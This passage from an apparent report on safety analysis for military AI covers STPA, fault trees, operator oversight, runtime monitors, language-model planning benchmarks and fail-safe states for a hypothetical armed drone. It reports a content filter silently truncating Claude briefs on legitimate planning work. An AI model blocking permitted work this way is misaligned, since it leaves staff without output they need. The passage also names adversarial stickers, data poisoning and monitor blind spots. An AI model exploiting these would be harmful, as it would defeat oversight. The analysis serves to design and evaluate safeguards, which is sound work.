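In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried a modified version on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, a much less dangerous product. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to suggest stakeholders, losses and hazards. The model produced 145 losses for 20 stakeholders, and then 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for under $2. With human supervision, they merged the hazards into 50. Some were useful to identify, such as recommending trails during hazardous conditions. Others, such as failing to personalise recommendations, were ordinary product complaints.

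Easily generated suggestions may help a team with little safety experience, but someone still has to read them. Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three of the 50 hazards, and they found that developers still had to judge which ideas were relevant and important.

STPA also reveals little about the inside of a learned model. An analyst can write that the operator might approve an attack on a bus because the recogniser labelled it a launcher, but the analysis doesn't predict which buses the model will mislabel, or how often. Leveson herself opposes AI in nuclear command systems, and argues that nobody can make it trustworthy enough for that purpose in the foreseeable future, even with new methods of analysis.

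### Treating the operator as a component

In STPA, the analyst puts the operator in the same diagram as the software and asks the same four questions about both. The analyst also asks what the operator needs to know, where that information comes from and what happens if it is late or wrong. This is more useful than recording "operator error" as a cause, because it identifies something the designers can change.

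Leveson and Thomas describe a university flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, even though identical pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not show this movement, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best remedy was to change the simulator's software rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

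People are still harder to analyse than software. They get tired, learn shortcuts and change how they treat a machine after seeing it make mistakes. Montes (2016), a US Air Force officer, found in the thesis *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* that STPA needed more guidance on how people contribute to accidents, and extended it to cover human engineering and the influence of organisations. For the armed aircraft, that influence would include the pressure on an operator whose commander complains about every refused attack.

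Interdependence analysis deals more directly with how a person and a machine share a task. Engineers break the work into small tasks and list the abilities each one needs. They then use four colours to grade how well the person and the machine can each do it, from fully capable to not capable at all. For each task, they ask three questions:

- Can the person see what the machine is doing (observability)?
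- Can the person tell what it will do next (predictability)?
- Can the person redirect or stop it (directability)?

Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, adapted the technique for the Navy's weapon safety reviewers and tried it on the invented delivery robots described earlier. The operator's screen has seven functions for supervising the robots, including taking manual control, checking the recipient by eye and aborting the delivery. Nagy and Miller acknowledge that the colour grades are subjective and that the technique does not completely solve the problem of evaluating machine learning. They note that in other systems a person may be unable to check each identification, and the programme may then have to accept the risk.

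The technique would identify much of what went wrong with the stored approval on the armed aircraft. The operator could not see that the switch still held the approval, could not predict the launch and, without a link, could not stop it. Simple changes to the screen would fix all three problems at sea with a steady link, but they would not help near the town while the link was jammed.

### How advice goes wrong between machine and person

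*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers a more detailed way to study the exchange. It models the person and the machine as two loops that each observe, orient, decide and act, perhaps at very different speeds. Analysts diagram the activities, mark each point where information passes between the loops, and apply a general list of possible failures. They then adapt the list to the system and trace each failure's causes and effects.

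The list comes from two sets of questions. One set concerns the person, who may use the machine's output as the designers intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. The other concerns six properties of the output:

| Property | Question | Example from the armed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the answer acceptable? | The recogniser mislabels one protected object in 50 |
| Bias | Do the errors follow a pattern? | Most of the errors are buses |
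| Variability | Does the same input always give the same answer? | A model that uses earlier frames labels the same picture differently |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the answer a lot? | The label flips between "launcher" and "lorry" as the aircraft turns |
| Uncertainty | Does the output show how sure the system is? | A doubtful label looks the same as a confident one |
| Robustness | Does performance fall gradually near the edge of the intended conditions? | Accuracy collapses in light fog |

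Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented AI adviser that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If the recommended sequence keeps changing or takes too long to understand, controllers may learn to ignore it, or they may accept it without understanding it. The same fault can lead to opposite human errors, and correcting one may encourage the other. For example, urging operators to trust the recogniser more would probably reduce missed targets but increase wrong attacks.

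The framework has not been tested with real operators, so it is mainly useful as a checklist. It does cover a gap in the fault tree, which used a single figure for how often the operator misses a mistake. That figure could change a great deal depending on how stable the label is or how the screen shows uncertainty.

### When operator approval is a real safeguard

An operator who approves the system's proposals makes the aircraft safer only by rejecting enough of the wrong ones. Nagy and Miller, like Nagy and Sivapragasam, recommend adding a person, partly to lower a function's grade. But Nagy and Miller also write that approval is "meaningless" if users don't know enough to judge how well the algorithm is performing.

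The operator first needs information that could reveal the mistake. If the screen shows only a tight crop of the target, the operator can't see the school next door. A wider view or a report from troops on the ground could give the operator a reason to disagree.

The operator also needs time and attention. In December 2023, an airliner that had declared a fuel emergency missed a chance to land earlier. British investigators, whom Larwood and colleagues quote, found that the air traffic controller "was faced with a complex and high workload scenario". Although controllers are trained for emergencies, this one missed an option because too much was happening at once. One incident can't show how often this occurs, but it is a reason not to assume that a trained person will notice everything.

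An operator can have too many proposals to check properly, even on a calm day. If 200 proposals arrive in an eight-hour shift and each takes three minutes to check, the checks will take ten hours. The operator has to skip some, rush them all or leave a backlog, and a force that wants quick attacks will not tolerate a backlog for long.

Deference is the hardest condition to assess. Nagy and Miller list overreliance among the ways an AI system can fail, and accidents have shown the danger. In 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado after their system misclassified it. Good performance can make the problem worse. If 98 percent of proposals are correct, an operator who approves everything will be right 98 percent of the time and will look like a careful operator for long periods.

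Records of approvals can help tell the two apart. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. With 200 independent proposals a day and an error rate of 2 percent, fewer than 2 percent of days should have no wrong proposals (0.98^200), so an operator who refuses nothing all day has probably missed a wrong one. However, monitoring does not protect the people attacked that day, and operators who know about it may refuse a few sound proposals to look attentive.

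Designers could also have the operator identify the object before the screen shows the recogniser's label. If the operator's answer differs from the label, the aircraft holds fire. This takes a few more seconds and does not help if the same disguise makes both the operator and the recogniser misidentify the object, but it prevents the operator from simply agreeing with the label. Trials would show whether this is worth the delay.

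The operator fails these tests near the town, with a jammed link and a few seconds to decide. The designers should then give no safety credit for the operator's approval, even if law or policy still requires it.

### Why software that only recommends can be consequential

Having a person make the final decision is a weak safeguard when that person depends on the program to know what there is to decide, though developers sometimes argue that it makes the program safe. An operator who has to watch 50 square kilometres will look where the recogniser points. The operator may examine a bus that the recogniser has marked as a launcher, but may never look at a group of people beside a real launcher if the recogniser fails to mark them.

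A recommendation can also do harm through its timing or order. Suppose a planning tool ranks ten possible targets and the operator has time to examine only the top three. The operator never considers the other seven because of the ranking, even though the tool sent no command to a weapon. In STPA, such a tool provides feedback to the operator, and the analyst asks how missing, late or misleading feedback could lead to an unsafe "release weapon" command.

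The error rate that people tolerate in ordinary software may be far too high for a military system. Nagy and Miller compare a program that suggests work shoes with one that has to distinguish a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower. Being right 90 percent of the time is good enough for suggesting shoes, but a weapon with that accuracy could destroy a hospital.

A practical test is to ask whether the operator would act differently if the recommendation were wrong, late or missing. If that different action could lead to an unacceptable loss, the software is consequential. If no error would change what the operator does, the software is harmless but probably useless. A tool that sorts last month's photographs for a training course may not be consequential, but it would become so if a unit began using it to choose tomorrow's targets.

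### How STPA compares with fault trees

| | Fault tree | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One precisely defined unwanted event | Losses, then every command in the system |
| Finds well | Combinations of failures, and parts with too little behind them | Unsafe commands, missing feedback, conflicting controllers and bad requirements |
| Tends to miss | Accidents in which every part works | Particular hardware faults, and how likely each scenario is |
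| Result | Sets of failures, with a probability if there are data | Scenarios and design requirements, without probabilities |

The division is not absolute, since an analyst could add "approval stays valid too long" to a fault tree. Pereira and colleagues object that fault tree analysis doesn't help analysts decide which events to include, so the result depends on their experience. They say an STPA assessment, by contrast, is complete once the analysts have examined every command. This is an advantage, but mainly in the third step. The analyst still has to imagine the circumstances that make a command unsafe and the reasons someone might give it, with no clear point at which either list is complete.

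Most of the direct comparisons come from STPA's developers. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, judged an STPA of an aircraft collision-avoidance system more complete than a fault tree by the research organisation MITRE. Abel and Leveson compared STPA with an independent hazard analysis of an Army Black Hawk helicopter's warning system and reported that STPA can identify more causes of hazards than traditional techniques. Leveson and Thomas write that in every such evaluation STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many others, often involving software.

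In the most persuasive of these tests, analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident. According to Leveson and Thomas, only STPA found the cause in some of those cases, though their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. People who invent a method are likely to be unusually good at using it, and a longer list of causes is not always better. The claim that STPA finds additional kinds of problem is still credible, because a search for broken parts would easily miss problems like those in the missile defence cases. There is less support for the claim that it finds everything a fault tree finds.

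Estimates of the effort differ widely. In a 2018 briefing, Leveson described the systems approach as orders of magnitude less expensive than traditional analysis. Hong and colleagues call STPA labour-intensive and dependent on experts, which they give as a reason software teams rarely use it. Both could be right, because finding a bad requirement before anyone writes the code can save a great deal of money, while a team new to the method may spend weeks learning it. A programme that has already built its aircraft saves less, since changes cost more by then.

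### Long lists without a ranking

The usual objection to STPA is that it produces more scenarios than anyone can deal with. An aircraft with 12 important commands, four kinds of unsafe action and five circumstances for each kind would have 240 unsafe cases. Four possible reasons for each case would make 960 scenarios. Because STPA assigns no probabilities, the list doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-billion coincidence from something that will happen every week.

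The method's defenders reply that the list does have an order. Leveson and Thomas point out that each result traces back to one or more losses, so stakeholders who rank the losses have also ranked the results. Pereira and colleagues suggest prioritizing the commands that do most to keep the system out of a hazardous state. Leveson and Thomas also defend leaving out likelihood at this stage, because analysts who argue about whether a pilot would probably recover in time may dismiss a danger that designers could have removed cheaply.

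The reply only partly succeeds. Ranking scenarios by loss would put the target's escape below civilian deaths, but hundreds of scenarios might end in civilian deaths, and they would all tie for first place. The commands that matter most would also include "release weapon", which accounts for many of those scenarios.

Designers can settle many of these ties by considering how burdensome the remedy is. Making an approval lapse takes a few lines of code, so they should do it without debating how often the accident would happen. A second radio or a new sensor adds weight and reduces the aircraft's range, so it is worth estimating roughly how likely the accident is before adding one.

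Once STPA has identified a scenario, a fault tree can be used to estimate its probability. Suppose navigation drops out just after one in 20 approvals, and in one in ten of those cases civilians arrive beside the target before navigation returns. If approvals have no time limit, one approved attack in 200 would endanger civilians. If each approval lapses after ten seconds, and the chance that civilians arrive within that time is one in 500, the figure falls to one in 10,000. If the force needs a lower figure, the designers can shorten the limit or require a fresh approval whenever navigation drops out.

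## What changes when the component is a learned model

A fault tree can include the chance that the armed aircraft's recogniser mislabels a bus, and STPA can be used to show why the wrong label is dangerous. Both methods treat the recogniser as a box that sometimes produces a wrong output. To protect against these errors, designers also need to know when they occur, what causes them, and whether anything on the aircraft can detect them. These things are harder to find out for a learned model than for a relay or a hand-written program.

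### How a learned model goes wrong

Programmers write ordinary software to meet a written specification, and testers check the software against it. Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a machine-learning system usually has no written specification. Its developers choose a set of examples and a training objective, and the specification is whatever those imply. If the system classifies vehicles, for example, nobody has written down what distinguishes a launcher from a bus, so reviewers have no rule to check.

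A learned model can also give a wrong label a high confidence score. Recognisers usually attach a score to each label, such as 0.99 for "launcher". The scores are calibrated if about 99 percent of the labels scored 0.99 are correct. The National Academies want learned components to provide calibrated scores, but developers can only calibrate them with data that closely resemble the conditions of use. Suppose they calibrate the recogniser at sea, where 10 in 1,000 labels scored 0.99 are wrong. Near the town, 100 in 1,000 might be wrong, and the operator's screen would still show 0.99.

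Unfamiliar conditions can greatly increase a learned model's error rate. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find runways in pictures from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. The model was wrong on 20.2 percent of the test pictures. On the same pictures, its error rate was 29.3 percent with heavy fog, 61.6 percent with heavy blur and 81.6 percent with heavy noise.

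An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Researchers have fooled vision systems by putting stickers on real objects, and the National Academies reported in 2025 that models' accuracy on a standard test of resistance to such attacks had not risen much above 70 percent. A fixed model repeats its mistakes, so a disguise that works against one aircraft will probably work against every other aircraft using the same model.

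With ordinary software, engineers can often contain a problem by dividing the program into modules and giving each its own requirements. They can't do this inside a typical neural network, because many of the same numbers help it recognise buses, lorries and launchers. Developers who retrain it to stop mislabelling buses may also change its answers about lorries. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adds that it is hard to know how to change a model to fix a problem found in testing. Designers therefore have to set requirements for the model's outputs, and testers have to repeat the old tests after every fix.

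Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, concludes that failure tables and fault trees are unsuitable for AI because engineers developed them for hardware that fails at random. This seems too strong for the aircraft as a whole, since the fault tree revealed how jamming weakens two safeguards at once, but it is more persuasive for the recogniser itself. An engineer who enters "mislabels object, probability 0.02" has learned nothing about why the error happens or how to prevent it. Khlaaf recommends building on system-level methods such as MIL-STD-882E, and Khlaaf and Myers West later defended fault trees against replacement by red-teaming. The criticism and the later defence are compatible if engineers use fault trees for the system around the model and examine the model in other ways.

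### Where the component begins and ends

Pai's example of a detector for No Entry signs at airports shows why the component should include more than the model. One program prepares the video for the detector. Another checks 12 successive outputs from the detector and confirms a sign only if enough of them are positive. Pai counts both programs as part of the machine-learning component, whereas an earlier analysis of a similar system counted only the detector.

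Software that prepares a model's input can cause errors even when the model has not changed. Hawkins and colleagues mention the common practice of converting brightness values from a range of 0 to 255 into a range of 0 to 1. If an update to the armed aircraft's camera software left out that conversion, the recogniser would receive values of up to 255 instead of up to 1. It could then produce nonsense labels even if the camera and the model each passed their own tests.

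The boundary also has to include the training data. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) studied AI aids for air and missile defence. For a ship defending itself, they drew two failure trees about training data, one for an incoming hostile attack and one for an attack on something that was not hostile. Bad training data can therefore contribute to both kinds of loss, and correcting for one may make the other more likely.

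Labels matter as much as images. In an eye-scan study cited by Hawkins and colleagues, three specialists labelled the scans first by majority vote and then by resolving their disagreements. The same model made 30 percent fewer errors with the second set of labels. Military labels may be worse, because analysts often can't inspect an enemy vehicle up close to check what it is.

For the armed aircraft, the component should therefore include the training pictures, their labels, the preparation software, the trained model, the score at which a label appears on the screen, and every later update, because changing any of these changes the recogniser. The supplier check in a criticality analysis should also cover whoever collected and labelled the pictures, since an enemy who slips false examples into the training data (an attack called data poisoning) can change the recogniser without going near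 the aircraft.

### A safety process for learned components

Devoid and Middendorf, engineers at the safety company A-P-T Research, describe a process for such components in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*. Engineers first decide how much rigor the component needs, then carry out four analyses to find hazards and a fifth to assess them. The last column applies each one to the armed aircraft.

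| Analysis | What it takes in | What it produces | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model's purpose and the safety functions that use its output | The points where a wrong output could contribute to a hazard | A wrong label can lead the operator to approve an attack |
| Operating domain | The operating envelope and the coverage of the training and test data | Conditions the data do not cover, and limits that keep the system out of them | No pictures show roads under snow |
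| Data | The origin, quality, quantity and cleaning of the data | Errors and oddities that could mislead the model | Two suppliers label covered lorries differently |
| Model | The model's structure and its responses to dangerous and harmless inputs | Evidence that it is too simple, or has fitted its examples too closely | It recognises only launchers with one pattern of paint |
| Module performance | The component's inputs, outputs, interfaces and test results | The errors that could cause an accident, and reference facts for checking outputs | A late label can point to the wrong vehicle |

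Engineers then reduce the risks with better data or with guardrails, which are usually software controls that block outputs outside set limits. They test whether these measures work and pass any remaining risk to the wider safety programme. For the snow-covered roads, they could collect winter pictures or block the aircraft from proposing targets in snow.

This order of work is sensible, but Devoid and Middendorf do not report testing it. Their best argument for the special analyses is that data determine the model's behaviour and that an ordinary software review does not examine the data closely enough.

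The AMLAS process by Hawkins and colleagues is more detailed and has six stages. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a car's pedestrian-braking system and reports that the process results in 34 pieces of safety evidence. The AMLAS data requirements cover relevance to the place of use, completeness, accuracy and balance. The guidance illustrates balance with a model for detecting kidney failure whose training data were 93.6 percent male, although doctors would use it for women too.

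Completeness is especially difficult. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that reads 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The aircraft's recogniser might have to handle 20 types of vehicle in six kinds of weather, at five times of day and with four degrees of cover, which makes 2,400. Supporting the earlier limit of one error in 150 takes 450 pictures per combination, so testers would need 1.08 million pictures. No force is likely to collect that many, so developers have to say which combinations are missing and why the gaps are tolerable, or remove those combinations from the operating envelope.

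AMLAS also requires a separate set of pictures for the final test, collected by people who look for realistic ways to make the model fail. The developers never see this set, because if they did, they could fix the particular mistakes without fixing the general weakness. Once the model is in use, the system logs the model's erroneous outputs, and engineers repeat the deployment stage for every update.

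### How a system detects a wrong answer

A fail-safe response needs a detected failure, and a mislabelled bus gives no obvious sign of one. Designers therefore have to add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the model's inputs or outputs during use. There are four common kinds of check:

- An operating-condition check compares readings such as height, position and light level with the operating envelope. Engineers can write it as fixed rules and verify it, but it misses errors that occur inside the envelope.
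- An unfamiliar-input check compares each picture with the training pictures. It can catch heavy fog, but a well-lit bus may look perfectly ordinary.
- A confidence limit rejects any label with a low score. Related checks look for unusual values inside the model. Neither is much use if the model is wrong in its usual, confident way.
- A disagreement check compares the answer with an independent sensor. At sea, radar could show that a supposed 150-metre warship is only 60 metres long. Near the town, it may not distinguish a bus from a launcher of similar size.

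A disagreement check could catch paint that fools a camera but not radar. But Dario and colleagues point out that complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network, so an independent check may be hard to build.

### What a monitor costs

Suppose the recogniser labels 1,000 objects and gets 20 wrong. A monitor catches 90 percent of the errors and trips wrongly on 5 percent of the correct labels.

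| | Monitor trips | Monitor stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Correct labels | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The monitor stops 18 errors, misses 2 and causes 49 needless aborts. It cuts the share of wrong labels among those that get through from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. But 73 percent of its trips are false alarms, so a crew may come to see it as a nuisance.

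As the recogniser improves, a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false. If the recogniser makes only 2 errors in 1,000, the same monitor catches 1.8 of them on average and causes about 50 needless aborts, so roughly 96 percent of its alarms are false. The crew may want to switch the monitor off, and for some missions they may be right. At sea, where the operator has time to check, losing 50 attacks could do more harm than the two errors. Near the town, with a jammed link, the monitor may be the only thing likely to stop an attack on a wrongly labelled target inside the boundary.

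A monitor with fewer false alarms usually misses more errors, so a fair comparison between monitors holds one of the two rates constant. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) does this for language models by setting each monitor's threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate on safe, familiar conversations, then measuring the share of unsafe conversations the monitor catches. A monitor with a 5 percent false-alarm rate on familiar material could have a much higher one on harmless but unfamiliar material, which is common in war.

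### How well monitors work in tests

Real monitors can do much worse than the one in the example above. Dario and colleagues added three monitors to their runway detector. One checked the aircraft's position and angle. Another compared each picture's brightness, colour saturation, complexity and number of edges with the training data. The third checked for unusual values near the model's output. The table gives their results per 1,000 ordinary test pictures.

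| Monitor | Errors stopped | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Model behaviour | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together, the monitors stopped about half of the errors but also rejected 39 percent of the correct answers. Of the 592 answers that got through, 105 (about 18 percent) were wrong, compared with 20 percent without any monitors. A pilot who relied on the monitored system would have far fewer answers to use and be hardly any safer in relying on them.

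The monitor of model behaviour was the most selective, rejecting 20 percent of the wrong answers and 8 percent of the correct ones. The other two rejected wrong and correct answers at nearly the same rate. This is partly by design, since a picture from outside the operating envelope should trigger the first monitor even if the detector is right.

Dario and colleagues then altered the pictures to see how the monitors coped with poor conditions. These are the results for the unfamiliar-input check.

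| Change to the pictures | Detector's error rate | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |
| Heavy defocus blur | 62% | 100% | 100% |

The check rejected almost all inputs with heavy fog or heavy defocus blur. It seldom rejected inputs with frosted blur, even though this nearly doubled the detector's error rate. With heavy noise, the monitor of model behaviour caught only 6 percent of the errors, probably because the noise also disturbed the internal values it relied on.

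Dario and colleagues consider many rejections acceptable in rare conditions. But for a military aircraft, smoke and poor visibility may be common, and an enemy can produce smoke deliberately. The researchers also conclude that their monitored system rejects too many good answers for safety-critical use. They used a small model and a simple check for unfamiliar inputs, so a better model and check may do well. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a monitor catches 90 percent of errors until somebody has measured its error detection in the conditions of use.

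The National Academies explain that a check for unfamiliar objects can miss a new kind of object if it uses the model's own representations, because a model learns to represent only what its training task requires. For example, a recogniser that learned to tell ships apart by their outlines might treat a hospital ship with a troopship's hull as familiar, because it never needed to represent the red crosses on the ship's side. Testers can try the check on new objects they have thought of, but they can't confirm before deployment that these resemble the new objects the system will encounter in the next war.

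Designers should therefore also use limits that work even if no one detects the error. Kroll and Berzins discuss setting bounds within which anything the model does would be safe, although the assumptions behind the bounds may be hard to confirm. The geographic limit check is one such bound, but it protects only what lies outside the boundary.

### One language model, many functions

Unlike the recogniser, which has one job, a general-purpose language model may summarise reports in the morning and rank targets in the afternoon. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. The figure does not show how many people checked the targets or for how long,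 but at that pace a wrong or missing entry could be consequential.

The criticality of a learned model depends on its task. The same model might summarise canteen complaints, where an omission would kill nobody, and compile a list of protected sites, where omitting a hospital could kill people. Designers should therefore grade each use separately, with its own losses, operating envelope and checks. They should also look for uses that depend on each other. If one model proposes targets and then compares them with the list of protected sites, the comparison is not an independent safeguard.

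Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models cannot practically be evaluated as a whole because they have no defined operating envelope and too many possible uses. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, similarly calls for assessing specific uses and contexts. This approach works if the force keeps to the uses it has assessed. A chat window makes that difficult because an officer can give the model a new task by typing a different question. Separate tools with fixed inputs and outputs would be less convenient but make the limits easier to enforce.

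Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) found large differences in performance even within one planning task. For *MA-Bench*, experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the briefs. Twenty models then carried out the mission analysis, in which a staff defines its problem before proposing a plan. The best model met 62 percent of the requirements, and more computation did not reliably improve scores. The 16 models in the main group passed 72 percent of the requirements for stating the limits on the operation, but only 31 percent of those for identifying what the commander still needed to know.

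About six in ten of the failures were omissions. One set of documents named seven partner governments, but a brief referred only to "willing regional partners". A monitor that looks for false or strange statements would not flag that phrase. An ordinary program could compare the brief with the list of partners, but it could not check for a judgement that appears in none of the documents. The models passed only 33 percent of the items that required such a judgement. Each brief also contained about three to five mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

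Safeguards in the models caused failures too. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence, without a refusal message. It stopped every brief for one crisis and four of five for another. This failure is easier to detect than an omission because a program can check whether a document is complete, but it could still leave staff without a brief when they need one.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, so their results don't show that a human staff would do better. A language model did the grading, though it agreed with the majority of four military planners on 78 percent of the items they checked. The differences between tasks are more informative than the 62 percent figure. A force could reasonably use such a model to list the limits in its orders but rely on it much less to identify missing information.

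*ARMOR 2025* (2026) gave 21 language models 519 prompts based on military law and doctrine, and found that they varied substantially in how well they followed the rules. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decisions and found severe gaps, with closed models consistently ahead of open ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) proposes measuring how often models choose civilian or dual-use targets in simulated conflicts. It used older models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. A programme would need to run such tests on the version it plans to deploy, with the instructions and documents that version will use.

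### When the model changes every month

A January 2026 Pentagon strategy requires adopting leading models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing a system once and then using it indefinitely no longer works, because generative models do many tasks and keep changing. If a supplier releases a model every month, an analysis that takes three months will always describe an old version.

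When only the model changes, engineers can reuse part of the earlier analysis, as they can when a system moves somewhere new. The losses, the list of tasks and the requirements for each task stay the same. Engineers have to measure the new model's errors and reset the monitors. A monitor that depends on values inside the old model may need rebuilding.

A small test can fail to show that a new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the old version made 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the new one makes 30 in another 1,000. If the versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. With 200 and 300 errors in 10,000 cases each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Testing both versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed, provided that the supplier has not seen them. Testers should report each task separately,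 because a new version that writes better summaries but misses more protected sites could have a higher average score and still be more dangerous.

A force could keep a tested version for ranking targets and let newer versions summarise maintenance records. The older version may make errors that the new one would avoid, but Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators learn not to trust a model when nobody has established how it fails, and then bypass it. For consequential tasks, a force could run the new version alongside the old one, without acting on the new version's answers, until it has enough cases to compare the two.

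## Choosing the safe state for each consequential component

When a monitor detects a wrong label or a dead camera, the aircraft has to do something safer than carrying on as before. For each consequential component, designers have to choose a state that the system can reach before harm occurs, using only the parts that still work, and can stay in until someone deals with the fault. They haven't finished deciding which components must fail safe until each one has such a state in every setting where the force will use it.

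The failure that makes a safe state necessary can also make it impossible to reach. Designers might plan for the armed aircraft to return to base if satellite navigation fails, but an aircraft that doesn't know its position may be unable to find the base. They might plan to hand doubtful decisions near the town to the operator, but the jamming that delays the picture may also cut the operator off. If no safe state exists, designers can add equipment that keeps the function going, give the job to another component, or exclude that setting from the operating envelope.

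### Six responses and what they need

| Response | What it needs | Where it may not work |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the weapon | A switch that opens without help from the failed part | On a ship that needs the weapon to stop an incoming missile |
| Abort the attack | A working command path and, after launch, somewhere harmless for the missile to go | In a town with streets on every side |
| Hold position | Fuel, a known position and clear airspace | Under fire, or above houses with little fuel left |
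| Return | Navigation, fuel and a safe place to land | Under jamming, or with a live missile stuck on its rack |
| Hand over to a person | A link, a current picture, a free operator and enough time | When the link is down or the operator has only a few seconds |
| Continue on a simpler controller | A separate controller that can do the job with the remaining sensors | When the job is to recognise a target |

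Most failures call for more than one safe state. After the weapon is locked, the aircraft still has to fly somewhere and land. If a missile has failed to leave its rack, the aircraft also has to land away from people and stay there until somebody can make the missile safe.

In its 2021 safety guide for unmanned systems, the Department of Defense recommends keeping the abort function separate from the AI software so that a fault in the AI can't block it. The function may also need its own command path. An aircraft that doesn't respond to a stop order sent to a whole group should still accept one addressed to it alone.

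Designers probably overrate handing over to a person more than any other response. Under the guide's procedure, the outgoing operator keeps control until the incoming one confirms that the necessary data have arrived. This avoids a gap with nobody in control, but it takes time. If the link adds two seconds and the new operator needs 15 seconds to understand the scene and three more to act, an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second covers two kilometres before the operator's action takes effect. If the boundary is one kilometre away, the aircraft has to turn before it calls the operator.

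### The missing guidance on fail-safe autonomy

An uncrewed aircraft has to detect and respond to problems that a pilot would otherwise handle. In *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems*, Demmick (2015) listed "fail safe autonomy" among six critical gaps in the Pentagon's 2007 guidance, which had too little on how autonomous systems should detect and respond to anomalies such as corrupted data, a successful cyberattack, or a first response that doesn't solve the problem.

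Demmick also cited the mid-air collision at Überlingen, where two aircraft both descended to avoid each other. Either descent might have worked if the other aircraft had climbed. Two armed aircraft that lose their links at the same time and return to the same waypoint at the same height could also collide, so designers need to check safe states against each other.

Three years later, *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Fornoff, 2018) still listed fail-safe autonomy among the areas without meaningful guidance or policy. The 2021 guide filled much of this gap.

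### What the 2021 guide recommends

Engineers following the guide describe a system by its states and modes. A state is a condition of the equipment, such as "weapon armed", and a mode is what the crew is using it for, such as transit, training or maintenance. The engineers then look for combinations and transitions that could be dangerous, such as a training exercise with a live firing circuit. A system that learns during use can create states that nobody has analysed. The guide therefore recommends letting the operator switch learning off, and keeping newly learned behaviour away from safety functions until someone has validated it.

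The guide introduces the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point where a person or a predictable program reviews what the autonomous software plans to do. The armed aircraft's geographic limit check is one example. A checkpoint can also confirm that the AI is making decisions at a suitable pace, and provide a fallback action if it isn't.

Where nobody can supervise a function, the Department of Defense recommends checkpoints that limit how long it runs, where it runs and how it can move the vehicle. For the armed aircraft, these limits might allow 20 minutes of searching inside a ten-kilometre square and forbid descent below 500 metres.

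Under several of the guide's precepts, a system that has a failure affecting safety should alert the operator, lose capability gradually and move to a safe state chosen in advance. The choice should take account of the place, the mission and any damage. In one of the guide's examples, an uncrewed boat's steering cable snapped, and the boat entered its preset safe state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch could have stopped it sooner, but a boat drifting in a shipping lane would need a further plan.

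The guide is more useful as a list of questions than as a set of requirements, because programmes may depart from a precept if they document the reason and the appropriate official approves the added risk. Some of the wording also became weaker. In Fornoff's 2018 draft, the operator "must" be able to abort the mission, but in the final version the operator "should" be able to, "if appropriate and feasible". The change is realistic, since no one can abort a mission when the communications link is down, but it also lets a programme call an abort function infeasible when it is merely expensive.

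### Fuzes that need two signs of launch

Designers can borrow from safety devices much older than AI. SAE, an engineering standards body, bases its guidelines for armed uncrewed systems on principles proven over many years on crewed aircraft.

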